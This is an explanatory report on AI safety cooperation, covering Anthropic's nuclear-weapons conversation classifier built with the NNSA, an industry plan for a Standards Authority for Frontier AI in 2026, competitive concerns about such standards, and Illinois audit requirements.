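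After a year of tests, the NNSA and Anthropic set out to build a classifier. They could not freely share their material because the NNSA had to keep some of its knowledge classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. According to Anthropic, the agency wrote a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a level of secrecy that allowed Anthropic's staff to build the classifier from it.

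The test material had to be artificial for the same reason. Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate more than 300 test prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The company ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the agency, which checked the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

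In a preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones. It labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. Since its only errors were missed weapons prompts, these figures reveal roughly how many of the prompts were harmful:

**harmful share = (1 − 0.962) / (1 − 0.948) ≈ 73%**

If there were about 300 prompts, only around 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.7% of harmless nuclear conversations would have a 1 in 20 chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them. The test therefore can't rule out a false-alarm rate that would be a serious nuisance in practice, because nearly all real conversations about nuclear topics are innocent.

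The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on part of Claude's real traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's testers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic concluded that the classifier worked well but gave no error rates for real traffic.

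In August 2025 Anthropic said it would share its "approach" with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. It was mainly offering a method, and a rival that wanted to follow it would need its own arrangement with the agency. Anthropic also wrote that it was making "these resources" available to other leading companies, but did not say whether they included the list of warning signs or the classifier.

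There is no clear evidence that a rival received either. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), published five months later, links to Anthropic's work as an example of a possible safeguard. It doesn't mention any other company adopting the classifier, and lists shared evaluation methods as possible future work. The Forum's 2025 workshops with nuclear security experts concentrated on the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of civilian plants. They largely avoided weapons development, the subject of Anthropic's classifier, partly because research on it requires classified information.

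The material may still have been shared privately. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, the Forum publishes material from this work only after experts have reviewed it, to avoid spreading harmful information.

The US government provided more expertise than pressure here. A White House memorandum called for this kind of testing in October 2024, but the NNSA had started six months earlier. British government staff likewise built a shared tool, Inspect. The disclosure laws don't require officials to contribute expertise or tools like these.

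### The safety talks of September 2026

Public alarm about AI rose sharply in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced systems, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the idea. Three days later OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on safety.

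The companies had begun their talks before the outcry in mid-September, although this sequence makes it look as if they gave in to public pressure. By OpenAI's account in Claims Journal, the talks were already several weeks old. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* also puts the first discussions before Amodei's essay. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to July, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an organization, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful models before release. The outcry may have sped up the talks or made the companies more willing to discuss them publicly.

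On September 24, The Information reported that the three companies planned to set up a standards body without government oversight, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They aimed to have it running by early 2027. They modeled it on FINRA, a private organization that regulates American brokerage firms (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Unlike the planned body, FINRA answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

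According to the Chinese journalist 李 (Li) in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, the new body would support outside testing of models before release and set rules for reporting safety and security incidents. It would also specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and accredit independent auditors. These functions don't include sharing tools.

The working group was still debating whether the authority should test models itself. Some members thought the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests models, might lack the resources to test increasingly complex ones. If the authority ran its own tests, companies might give it software or test questions. But it would have to hide the questions from the companies to keep the results reliable, so rivals still wouldn't receive one another's tests.

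In late September the authority was still only a plan. The group had discussed candidates to lead the authority, including some it hadn't yet contacted, and had not decided who could join. Stan adds that the authority's enforcement powers were undefined.

Li reports one direct link between the plan and the government. The White House had drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly objected. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before it got further involved. If this account is right, officials pushed the companies towards common standards, though not shared tools. But the account relies on unnamed sources, and President Trump was publicly dismissing warnings about AI as a hoax.

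OpenAI also supports Appia, a separate project to turn international standards into practical criteria for outside assessors. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes Appia's planned specifications as open, so smaller developers should be able to use them too. Those developers would learn what an assessor checks, but would still need their own safeguards to pass.

### Would the standards favour large companies?

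Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to a few companies choosing them. Cohere competes with those companies, so Gomez has a commercial interest in the dispute, but the concern is reasonable.

Rules that apply to every company can still burden small ones more. Suppose meeting a standard costs $5 million a year. That is 0.025% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, and 10% for one that earns $50 million. The large company may also have designed the standard around tests and classifiers it already owns, which the small one would have to build or buy.

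The authority could reduce this advantage by giving smaller developers some of its members' safety tools. The reported plan doesn't include this, which makes Gomez's objection harder to answer. The authority could also exempt smaller companies, as the state laws do for their heaviest duties. According to Li, the working group didn't expect its first assessments to cover Meta or many developers of open models. But if those developers' models became capable enough, they could later have to meet standards they had no part in writing.

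Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum said in the same account that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating a new organization, whether or not it solves the problem. That month, Bill Gates also argued that self-regulation isn't enough for AI.

### Outside auditors

Audits are a different remedy that lets outsiders see some of a company's private material without giving its rivals any tools. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the Illinois auditors will check whether a developer has met the law's requirements for its framework. They might find, for instance, that a company had skipped a test it promised to run.

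An audit can correct a flattering report, which disclosure alone may not do. A company may also find an audit easier to accept because it doesn't give competitors a classifier or any attack records.

Amodei's essay called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, but Illinois had already made audits compulsory in July, so the alarm in September did not cause the requirement. The law may help explain why the three companies want their planned authority to accredit auditors. They will have to hire auditors starting in 2028, and the authority would give them a say in who qualifies, but no direct evidence shows that this is their motive.

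An auditor that works for several developers may learn how their safeguards compare. Its staff could perhaps warn one company that its monitoring misses a kind of failure they learned to look for elsewhere, but they presumably couldn't hand over another company's software that catches it.
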